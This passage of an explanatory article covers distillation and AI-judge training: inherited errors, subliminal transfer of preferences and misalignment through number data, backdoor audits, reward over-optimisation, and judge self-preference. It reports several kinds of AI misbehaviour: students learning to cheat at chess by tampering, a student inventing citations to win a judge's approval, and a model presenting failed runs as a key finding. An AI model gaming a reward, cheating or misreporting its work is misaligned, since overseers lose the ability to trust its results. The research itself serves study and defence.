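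| Task | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.8% | 21.7% | 36.3% | 34.7% |
| Common sense | 39.2% | 38.5% | 36.7% | 31.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 27.8% | 27.5% | 47.6% | 50.4% |
| SuperGPQA (specialist knowledge) | 37.8% | 37.5% | 59.7% | 65.6% |

On specialist questions, the Qwen3 teachers favoured the wrong answer more than 50% of the time, which is worse than chance, and the largest teacher did worst. Zhan and colleagues conclude that teachers often assign a higher probability to wrong solutions than to right ones. However, the measure doesn't test the teacher's judgement alone, because it also depends on the probability the student assigned to each answer. It also adds up penalties over all tokens, so a short wrong answer may score better than a long right one.

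*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* measures the average reward per token for a student's right answers minus the average for its wrong ones. For the strongest of four teachers, a 4-billion-parameter model with extra reinforcement learning, this difference stayed negative, and its student remained near 2% on the 2025 AIME. The difference also started negative for a weaker 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, but it turned positive during training, and this teacher produced the best student. Developers can calculate the difference before a long run if they have some questions with known answers.

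### Auditing a distilled model

An audit should use sampled answers because greedy decoding can miss inherited errors. An error with a probability of 20% never appears under greedy decoding if the correct continuation has a probability of 80%. The forward-KL Qwen3 students produced almost perfectly valid lists under greedy decoding, but their samples contained the planted error at close to the teacher's rate. Greedy decoding did reveal some damage in Olmo 3 and Llama students.

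*ErrOPD* recommends measuring how often the student already makes each of the teacher's errors before distillation, since a rate near 0.1% can be enough for reverse KL to spread the error. If an error occurs once in 1,000 answers, an auditor who samples 800 answers has a 45% chance of seeing no example of it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 samples.

*Inherited or Learned?* (2026) describes a larger test for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt activates. Every model answers the same 120 instructions in eight versions, and answers each version eight times, which gives 7,680 answers per model. Because the teacher and student get identical prompts, their error rates can be compared directly. The test also includes students trained on the teacher's text without its token probabilities, which helps show how a behaviour was passed on. Another useful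 control is a student distilled from a teacher without the error, as the experiment with overrunning lists showed.

Audits also need to count unfinished or unreadable answers. *ErrOPD* examined 13 groups of saved models, each containing both healthy and failing ones. Choosing the model with the best score on readable answers alone picked a failing one in 62% of the groups, versus 30% for a random choice. Scoring unreadable answers as zero never picked a failing one, although 13 groups is a small sample.

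Length limits can reverse a comparison in the same way. With λ = 2, extrapolation lowered AIME accuracy by 4 to 5 points under a limit of about 16,000 tokens and raised it by about as much under a limit of 32,000. Reporting the share of cut-off answers next to accuracy would reveal the cause.

A low KL divergence from the teacher is poor evidence that a student is sound. It can mean that the student has learned the teacher's skills, copied its errors or fallen into a loop. Independent checks of correctness can distinguish these cases, but auditors have to know which errors to look for. To find candidates, they could adapt the search for unfamiliar phrases in the mathematics run, listing what the teacher writes often and the student rarely writes before distillation, then checking which of those habits appear in the student afterward. This method can find only habits visible in the text.

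## How the teacher's preferences and values pass to the student

A teacher's answers can be correct and still express its opinions, tone and refusal habits. A student trained to match those answers can acquire all of these along with the teacher's skills. Some traits are visible in the training text, but others have passed to students through lists of numbers that show no trace of them to a reader.

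### Traits that a reader can see

Suppose a teacher declines 20% of questions about politicians and leans towards one party when it answers the rest. A fully optimised student would do the same. If developers delete the refusals before fine-tuning, a fully optimised student would answer all of these questions but still lean towards that party.

Fine-tuning on a narrow flaw can also make a model broadly *misaligned*. After Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security holes, the models expressed harmful aims in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Models trained on the same code stayed aligned when the user in the training prompts asked for insecure code for educational purposes. A filter that searches for malicious opinions would miss this code, because only a security check reveals the flaw.

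A trait can also be spread so thinly over a dataset that no single example looks suspicious. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) tested this in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, using 740,000 existing pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better. A small OLMo model scored every pair by how much an instruction to be sycophantic, or to agree with the user no matter what, shifted the model towards the better answer. If the instruction raised the log-probability of the better answer by 2 and that of the worse one by 0.5, the score was 1.5 before an adjustment for length. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs made all five students, four of them unrelated to the scoring model, more sycophantic than training on random pairs did. Training on pairs selected with an instruction to be evil likewise increased misaligned answers.

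In *phantom transfer*, a teacher with a hidden preference, such as for the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, answers everyday instructions. A judge model that has been told the preference then removes every answer in which it detects even a subtle hint of it. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) write in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that students still acquire the preference, even some that started from a different model than the teacher. Later analyses found that the filter had missed faint traces in the text that people and judge models can often identify.

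### Numbers that pass on a preference

In the best-known experiments, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out readable traces altogether. Their paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature*, calls the effect *subliminal learning*. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out any answer that broke the numerical format, leaving only digits, spaces and basic punctuation. The student, a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano without the instruction, trained on 10,000 of the remaining answers and then answered 50 variations of a question about its favourite animal.

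To test whether misalignment passes to the student, the team made a teacher by fine-tuning the larger GPT-4.1 on insecure code. They also removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In a third experiment, the same teacher wrote solutions to grade-school math problems, and the team kept only correct solutions that a judge model rated as well aligned. This filter removed 56% of this teacher's solutions, compared with 12% and 23% for two aligned teachers.

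| Teacher's trait | Student's training text | Student before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loves owls | Numbers | names owls 12% of the time | over 60% |
| Misaligned | Numbers | 0% misaligned answers | about 10% |
| Misaligned | Math solutions | about 0% misaligned answers | about 8% |

Training on numbers from a model without the owl instruction produced no comparable shift. Students of aligned teachers gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. Some of the misaligned students' answers recommended murder or endorsed the elimination of humanity, though the math solutions contained nothing similar.

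The trait passed reliably only when teacher and student came from the same *base model*, the model each was adapted from. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano didn't reliably change the preferences of Qwen2.5-7B, or vice versa. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, and an OpenAI developer has said that they share a starting point. This suggests the numbers didn't contain a readable message about owls, because other models should have picked that up too.

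Results were less consistent with openly available models. In Qwen2.5-7B, Cloud and colleagues found large effects for a few animals, including cats and penguins, and weak or negative effects for most others. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría independently confirmed the effect in Qwen and, more weakly, in Google's Gemma, but found almost none in the French model Ministral (*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

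Political preferences passed on more strongly than preferences for animals. A Qwen student trained on ordinary numbers named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of answers, while one trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured him did so in about 78%. Qwen normally declined to answer 20% to 25% of such questions, but it refused less often after training on numbers from teachers with a favourite politician, so a student's caution about politics can weaken without any political text in its training data.

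### What the theorem proves

Cloud and colleagues also prove that a student's first training step can't take it away from its teacher if both start from the same parameters. Suppose the teacher's training changes the shared parameters by εd, where d is a direction and ε is small. The student is trained to match the teacher's outputs on some prompts x, with half the squared difference as its loss. Let J(x) be the matrix that converts a small change in parameters into the resulting change in outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about εJ(x)d, and the student's first step is proportional to

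$$s=\mathbb{E}_x\left[J(x)^{\top}\left(f_{\text{teacher}}(x)-f_{\text{student}}(x)\right)\right]\approx\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\,d\right]$$

The inner product of two directions is positive if they point partly the same way. Here it is

$$d\cdot s\approx\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[d^{\top}J(x)^{\top}J(x)\,d\right]=\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_x\left\|J(x)\,d\right\|^2\ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, and this one is zero only if the teacher's training, to a first approximation, left its outputs on these prompts unchanged. So if a small gradient step on some loss made the teacher favor owls and also changed the numbers it generates, a small enough training step towards those numbers lowers the student's value of that same loss too.

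In a simple example, a model has two parameters, u and v, that both start at zero. Its preference for owls is u, and its output on number prompts is u + v. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises u to 0.1, so its number output also rises to 0.1. Training a student to match this output raises u and v equally, because they affect the output equally, and stops when each reaches 0.05. The student then matches the teacher's numbers exactly but has half the teacher's preference for owls. If the student had started with v at 0.5, training it to match the same numbers would have lowered both parameters by 0.2, reducing its preference for owls.

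The theorem covers one small step and doesn't give a minimum size for the effect. After that step, the student's parameters differ from the teacher's starting point, and nothing in the proof prevents later steps from undoing the gain. The experiments trained students over many steps on thousands of sampled and filtered answers. The owl teacher also got its preference from an instruction in its prompt rather than from changed parameters, so the proof doesn't directly apply to it, although the team got similar results with fine-tuned teachers. The theorem is therefore compatible with a preference for some animal failing to transfer, and can't alone explain a jump from 12% to 60%.

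A small image classifier comes closer to the theorem's conditions. Cloud and colleagues gave it 50 extra outputs that played no part in recognising digits. They trained a teacher on handwritten digits, then trained a student to match only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student learned to recognise digits with high accuracy if it shared the teacher's starting parameters. A student with different starting parameters failed, though first training it to imitate the teacher's initial outputs restored part of the effect.

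### Where the signal is

Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to *divergence tokens*, the few positions at which teachers with different preferences would continue a sequence differently. A cat-loving teacher and an owl-loving teacher might write long lists of numbers that differ in only one digit. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), excluding these tokens from training eliminated the effect. Schrodi and colleagues also found evidence against a rival explanation, that certain numbers are tied to certain animals inside the model, so that making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. The preference still passed to the student when the training data contained no such numbers.

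Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but not why learning a few digits would make a model like cats. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the student learns a *steering vector*. A language model represents text internally as lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour. They measured how the instruction to love cats shifted the teacher's activations on average, and how training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's. The two shifts pointed in similar directions.

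They then removed the teacher's shift while the teacher wrote the numbers, and the student acquired almost none of the preference. When they reset the student's activations along its own shift to their original values, more than half of the acquired behaviour disappeared. The explanation also helps predict which preferences will pass on. Across 16 animals, students tended to learn preferences for those whose vectors worked best when added directly to an untrained model (a correlation of 0.75). Because different models represent the same concept differently, a vector from one would be of little use to another.

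The vector doesn't account for everything, as Blank and colleagues acknowledge. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested the vector explanation on a skill that no simple instruction could produce. Their teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, and the student learned from the teacher's token probabilities on unrelated text. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, and those of a steering vector trained directly on the task explained 39%. On inputs halfway between those used in training, the student explained 29% and the vector 11%, so the student had learned something more general than a single vector at one layer could reproduce.

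### Whether the effect depends on low-rank training

Most experiments on open models use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. It freezes each of the model's original weight matrices W₀ and learns two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The *rank* r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α sets the size of the change. Full fine-tuning of a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns can change all 16 million entries, while a rank-8 adapter for it has only 64,000.

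Nief and colleagues found that preferences passed on best at intermediate LoRA ranks and not at all under full fine-tuning. They concluded that the effect is an artifact of LoRA. The effect also depended on the *system prompt*, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. Qwen's default prompt identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. The table shows how often a rank-32 student of a wolf-loving teacher named wolves, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

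| System prompt in training | System prompt in the test | Answers naming wolves |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 50.4% |
| Qwen | Empty | 12.9% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 95.7% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 0.7% |
| Empty | Empty | 16.0% |

When the team trained the student with the Qwen prompt and tested it with an empty one, the rate stayed at or below about 13% at every rank. The student's preference depended largely on the words of its prompt. When the team switched the adapter on only at the word "Qwen", most of the effect remained for the animals they tested.

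Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning, in three different models. But Feng and colleagues showed that both results depended on the training settings. Nief and colleagues had compared all ranks at one learning rate, although low ranks need a much higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, the preference was strongest at rank 1 and weakened steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 different sequences, full fine-tuning also passed the preference on strongly, but repeating a small dataset didn't have the same effect.

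The transfer therefore doesn't require LoRA, though LoRA greatly reduces the amount of data needed. Feng and colleagues suggest that a tightly constrained student can't easily memorise thousands of sequences, so it instead makes one simple change that helps predict them all, such as coming to like cats. Penalising large weight changes also strengthened the effect. Such regularisation can help a student avoid a teacher's random errors, but it also makes the student more likely to pick up a hidden preference. The team reports results for each LoRA rank at the learning rate that gave the strongest preference, so the figures show how large the effect can get rather than what a typical run would produce.

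The *Nature* experiments with GPT models can't settle whether this transfer depends on LoRA, because OpenAI doesn't disclose its fine-tuning method. The digit classifier is better evidence, since its students were trained without LoRA.

When preferences don't transfer to a particular model, the cause may also be the training method more than the model. Hu and colleagues found almost no transfer in two Llama models with standard LoRA. The same datasets did change the students' preferences when the researchers trained only the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input. Ministral showed almost no effect under one set of training choices, which is therefore weak evidence that it is immune.

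### Related traits, pictures and cheating

Students don't always acquire exactly the trait their teacher had. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained students on data from teachers with 30 preferences in each of several categories, then measured how much more likely each possible answer became. Data from a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75% of 900 cases, another trait, often a closely related one, gained more than the teacher's own. The same broad groups of related traits appeared in five models, which suggests a more regular effect than the erratic results for single animals.

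The student may also learn a topic without the teacher's attitude to it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers that either loved or hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-hating teacher named cats 39% of the time, compared with 42% for students of the cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. Attitude did pass on for the colour crimson, which students named as a favourite in 65% of answers when their teacher loved it and 3% when their teacher hated it.

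Amjith and colleagues also found effects on images, although the students had trained only on numbers. In 53 of 56 students, internal representations of unrelated pictures moved towards the teacher's trait. When an image generator used a student that had learned the cat trait to interpret its prompts, the share of pictures with cats rose by 8.9 percentage points for one prompt. Students that had learned a colour or art-style trait had almost no effect on the generator's pictures.

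Dubiński and colleagues tested behaviour closer to what developers worry about. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students trained only on numbers, but answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. Another teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Its students attempted to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of other teachers.

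Both experiments used the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens instead of sampled text. When the student learned from sampled numbers alone, the French habit peaked at 17% and took 50 times as many examples. The chess rates come from only 64 games per student, but all three students cheated in at least half of their games.

None of these language-model experiments used on-policy distillation. Feng and colleagues leave open whether hidden traits transfer in the same way when a model distils from itself on-policy. The question matters because hidden traits transfer most reliably when the teacher and student began as the same model, as they did in many recent systems.

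### What filtering can ensure

A content filter can remove refusals, slogans, wrong answers and open expressions of malice, all of which often appear in a teacher's text. When Cloud and colleagues had teachers that preferred a particular animal write computer code, 2.5% to 5.4% of the samples contained the animal's name, and a judge model found subtler references in fewer than another 1% of samples.

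Removing recognisable signs of a trait from the training data doesn't remove the statistical signal. A judge model did no better than chance at detecting the trait in the filtered data, and showing the student the same examples in its prompt, without training, had no effect. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.50. Limiting what the teacher can write may not help either, since preferences passed on more strongly when the same researchers restricted the numbers to single digits. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) warned in *Subliminal Learning*, an early summary of the research, that filtering may be insufficient "even in principle".

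That warning applies to filters based on meaning. Removing divergence tokens works better, but a developer has to know which alternative teachers to compare. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) estimates which tokens influence the student most and finds that filtering by these estimates isn't reliable. For most animals, the most influential tokens were largely divergence tokens, but divergence tokens worked less well on OLMo. Training on the tokens with the least estimated influence sometimes passed on as much of the preference as training on a random selection, so removing the tokens with high estimated influence doesn't guarantee that the rest are safe.

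Hu and colleagues instead look for the cause of the data, by searching for a readable instruction that makes the data as probable as possible. In theory, if an instruction produced the numbers, no other instruction predicts them as well, because only an exact match brings the forward KL from the teacher to zero. The method identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, and also worked on data that had barely changed a student's preferences. It was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector instead of an instruction. This is a serious limitation, because an unwanted trait in a real teacher would more likely come from training than from a known prompt.

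Giving the teacher and student different base models blocks most of the purely numerical effect. Dubiński and colleagues found that a teacher skilled at counting letters passed some of that skill through unrelated answers to a student with the same base model, but not to one with a different base model. Using different base models doesn't protect against phantom transfer or the selected preference pairs, both of which affected unrelated models.

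Developers therefore also have to test the trained student, preferably against a control student whose teacher lacks the trait. A test with an empty system prompt would have understated the trait, putting the wolf student at 13% instead of 50%. Feng and colleagues report that some students answer "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal but mention the teacher's animal in everyday answers, so direct questions can miss most of the effect. A clean result also applies only to the training method used. The same 25,800 number sequences left a fully fine-tuned student at 3%, low enough to pass such a test, but took a rank-1 student to 87%.

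## Rewards from a stronger model's verdicts

A teacher can also grade the student's answers without writing any of its own. The student then earns the most reward by writing whatever the teacher rates highest. That answer may be better than anything the teacher could write, or it may only look better to the teacher.

### From verdicts to rewards

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* in 2022 to replace human judgments of which answer is less harmful. In the usual recipe, the student writes two answers to each prompt. A judge model reads the prompt, both answers and a written principle or list of criteria, and chooses the better answer. Many judges favour an answer because of its position, so developers often ask the judge again with the answers in reverse order.

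The developers then train a reward model to predict the verdicts. If it gives answers a and b the scores r(a) and r(b), the predicted probability that the judge prefers a is

$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

If one response scores two points higher than another, the modeled probability that the judge prefers it is 88%. Training the reward model adjusts its scores to maximize the probability of the judge's actual verdicts. The student then trains by reinforcement learning on those scores, usually with a KL penalty for diverging from the starting model.

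A reward model takes little compute to run, but it adds its own errors to the judge's. Developers can avoid this by using the judge directly throughout training. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, found that judges of this kind are much better at ranking answers than at supplying the single number that reinforcement learning needs. A common method compares each answer with the student's most likely answer and uses the judge's probability for the verdict "A" as the reward. If the judge reasons in writing first, this probability often collapses and no longer reflects how much better the answer is.

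Their alternative compares the student's answers to a prompt with one another and rewards each for the number of comparisons it wins. If four answers win three, two, one and no comparisons, GRPO reinforces the top two. The judge votes several times on each pair. If the verdicts are circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the software overrules those with the least support. Training this way raised the student's score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with an AI judge, from 35.8% to 41.3%. Its score on MMLU-Redux, a set of knowledge questions with known answers, also rose, from 52.9% to 57.3%, so the improvement wasn't limited to tests scored by an AI judge.

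Some answers in a group usually win more often than others, so this reward can still distinguish between them when a reward for beating a fixed reference answer no longer can because they all beat it. The ceiling is the answer the judge would rank highest among all possible answers.

### When the highest-rated answer is wrong

Suppose a student answers correctly 10% of the time and gives an ordinary wrong answer 89.9% of the time. The remaining 0.1% of its answers are wrong but supported by a convincing invented citation. The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers, 5% of the ordinary wrong ones and 95% of those with an invented citation. Before training, the judge's verdicts are therefore correct for about 94% of the student's answers.

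The table applies the earlier formula for the optimum of a reward with a KL penalty of weight β. The reward is the judge's acceptance rate.

| Penalty weight β | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14% | 10% |
| 1 | 23% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 98% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 40% |
| 0.005 | 95% | 0.5% |

Rewarding the student according to the judge's verdicts raises its accuracy from 10% to 98% when the penalty is moderate, whether or not the judge could have answered the questions itself, but when the penalty is weak, the student learns to invent citations. The judge's accuracy on the student's current answers doesn't reveal this problem, because the ceiling depends on the judge's worst mistake among all the answers the student could learn to write.

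Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this rise and fall in 2022. They treated a large reward model's scores as the true scores, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and then optimised language models against the smaller reward models. The true score rose and then fell as the optimised model moved away from its starting point. When they optimised by picking the best of many samples, the true score followed the curve d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and a and b are constants. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b).

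A year later, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether combining several reward models prevents the decline. It helped, especially when the models came from separate pre-training runs. Some flaws remained because all the reward models made similar mistakes.

### Whether judging is easier than answering

A judge can train a student to surpass the judge's own ability if recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. Checking a completed sudoku takes far less work than solving it, and a judge that compares two solutions only has to find an error in one of them. The critique experiment described earlier supports this, since teachers could list errors that their own token probabilities barely penalised.

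In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models compare their own answers in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming with those of seven other models. They measured how often each model picked the right answer when exactly one of the two was right. Models that answered more questions correctly were also better judges, with correlations of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 in factual knowledge and 0.90 in programming, though judging may still be easier than answering.

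Judging is hardest when the judge would have got a question wrong and the student gets it right. In these cases, Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest judge, chose its own wrong answer over the other model's right one 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% in factual knowledge. Weaker judges did this less often. But when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in mathematics, it was right to do so 97% of the time.

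These results are compatible because the strongest judge was rarely wrong. Suppose a judge has the right answer to 96 of 100 disputed problems and always chooses it. On the other four, it chooses its own wrong answer three times. It has then chosen its own answer 99 times and been right in 96 of them, but it has chosen the other model's better answer in only one of four cases. A student close to the judge's level would get mostly sound rewards, but one that had begun to surpass the judge would often lose reward when it was right and the judge was wrong.

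The 86% figure doesn't prove that the judge is biased towards its own writing, because a judge that can't solve a problem might choose the same wrong answer whoever wrote it. The ceiling falls in both cases, but using another judge of similar ability would help only against bias. Chen and colleagues found that judges made fewer of these mistakes when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

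### Judges that favour their own answers

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) linked this kind of *self-preference* to a model's ability to recognise its own text. GPT-4 was the best of the three models tested at telling its own summaries from others.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared answers that were about equally good, to separate bias from real differences in quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, with each pair shown in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own both times. As a baseline, they measured how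 often it chose a designated answer both times when other models had written both answers.

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. More capable models weren't reliably fairer. Llama-3.2-3B appears neutral only because its verdict almost always changed when the order of the answers changed.

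These figures depend on GPT-5 and Gemini, whose scores had a correlation of only 0.66. If both underrate a model's style, that model will seem to overrate itself. The baseline is also weaker than it looks, because either answer in a pair can be the designated one and the baseline therefore mostly measures how consistently a judge decides. A judge that writes long answers and scores long answers higher would still seem to favour itself. In training, however, favouring its own style has much the same effect as favouring its own text, because both reward the student for writing like the judge.

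Asking for separate verdicts on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority verdict, reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% among the strongly biased models.

A model can also miss flaws in its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks from the research group Epoch AI. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A judge model that misses this kind of mistake would reward a student model for making it.

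### Students that resemble their judge

During training and testing, a judge usually grades a student's text rather than its own. The judge's preference for its own style still matters if the student learned from the judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use that term for the resulting inflated scores. The effect can occur when the judge and the model that wrote the training text are the same, when they belong to one family, or when one learned from the other.

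In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The team fine-tuned separate copies of two base models on each set of answers, and the three teachers then judged the students. To measure leakage, the team averaged the win rates a student got from its own teacher and from the other student's teacher, then calculated how far its own teacher's rate was above that average, as a percentage of the average. If a student wins 64% of comparisons according to its own teacher and 36% according to the other, the average is 50% and the leakage score is 28%. The table gives the mean of both students' scores for each pair of teachers.

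| Base model and pair of teachers | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| Mistral-7B, Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| Mistral-7B, GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, GPT-4o and Gemini | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Llama and Gemini | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, GPT-4o and Llama | 1.0% | 2.3% |

The effect was large in every pair that included Gemini and almost absent between GPT-4o and Llama. A score near zero means two judges agree about which student is better, but they might agree because they have similar tastes. If GPT-4o likes the style of Llama's student as much as Llama does, this measure can't detect it.

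Li and colleagues also found that leakage grew with the share of training text from the related model, and that the smallest students benefited most. They suggest that small models mainly pick up surface features such as format. A student can therefore appear to catch up with stronger models on a benchmark with a related judge when it has mostly learned the judge's style.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

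Choosing an unrelated judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. If c is how often two models agree and c₀ is how often they would agree by chance given their accuracy, their similarity is

$$\kappa=\frac{c-c_0}{1-c_0}$$

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right on 64% of questions and share a wrong answer on about 1.3%, so their expected agreement, c₀, is 0.653. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, κ is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full measure uses each model's probabilities for all the options, not just its first choice.

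The team had nine judge models mark answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. Across all nine judges, the average correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received was 0.84. After an adjustment for the graded model's accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

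Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. This weakens one of the main defences against a bad judge, which is to consult several. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time give a correct majority verdict 90% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time if they always make the same mistakes. When judges share mistakes, a student that exploits one judge's mistake would also get a high score from the others, including any the developers kept aside for testing.

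### How many true labels a judge can replace

Developers can correct for a judge's bias if they have some answers labelled with their true correctness. The judge marks a very large number of answers, and developers use the labelled ones to estimate how far its marks are off on average. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true labels, measuring a model's accuracy to a given precision requires 1 − ρ² times as many labels as it would without a judge.

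Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of true labels needed, whatever method the developers use to correct its bias.

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge grades 90% of the answers correctly. The judge is most useful if its only mistakes are rejecting correct answers. Even then, ρ² is only 0.44, and a test that would have needed 1,000 true labels still needs about 560. A judge that accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time, but it saves no labels because its marks carry no information. In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found smaller savings than the limit allows.

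The theorem is about measuring a model, so it doesn't rule out training a student that surpasses its judge. But if developers believe this has happened, using the same judge to confirm it can reduce the number of true labels they need by at most half.

### Weak judges that train stronger reward models

If no stronger judge exists, developers can use a weak one to train a more capable reward model, hoping it will correct the judge's mistakes. Burns and colleagues tried this and recovered only about 10% of the performance gap between the weak judge and the same capable model trained on ground-truth labels.

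Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested whether such a reward model still works when the prompts, writing styles and standards of judgement change. They used three datasets of preferences about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. A small model was trained on the true labels for half of a dataset's training examples, then labelled the other half to train a larger model. In one experiment, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters labelled examples from HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset, for a Llama model with 8 billion. The table shows how often each reward model picked the preferred answer, where guessing would score 50%.

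| Reward model trained on HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Same student trained on true labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

The student beat its teacher on all three datasets, but on Anthropic Helpful it was only slightly better than guessing. A developer who tested it only on HelpSteer3 would have missed this. Students trained this way scored at least as high as their teachers in 23 of the 24 transfers to a new dataset, so the larger model usually kept its advantage on new data even when its accuracy fell.

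The weak labels caused only a small part of the loss. On new datasets, these students scored an average of 6.4 points below a large model trained on true labels from the new dataset itself. A large model trained on true labels from the original dataset already scored 5.2 points below that standard, so the teacher's mistakes account for only about 1.2 points. Le and colleagues reduced those 1.2 points to 0.2 by penalising changes to the student's internal activations during training, but most of the total loss remained. A better judge would therefore not have solved the problem without examples closer to the new setting.

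## Training a model on its own outputs

Developers of the strongest models have no better model to use as a teacher. They can instead train a model using its own grades or corrections of its answers. This training can't add outside facts, but it can raise scores because a model's probabilities contain more information than any single sampled answer.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use the term *sharpening* for training that moves a model's probability onto the answers it already rates highest. The rating, or self-reward, can be the probability the model gives to the whole answer, its verdict when prompted to judge the answer, or how often the same final answer recurs across its samples. A fully sharpened model always gives the answer with the highest self-reward.

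Let R be the starting model, and let the self-reward be ln R(y). With a KL penalty of weight β, the best student is

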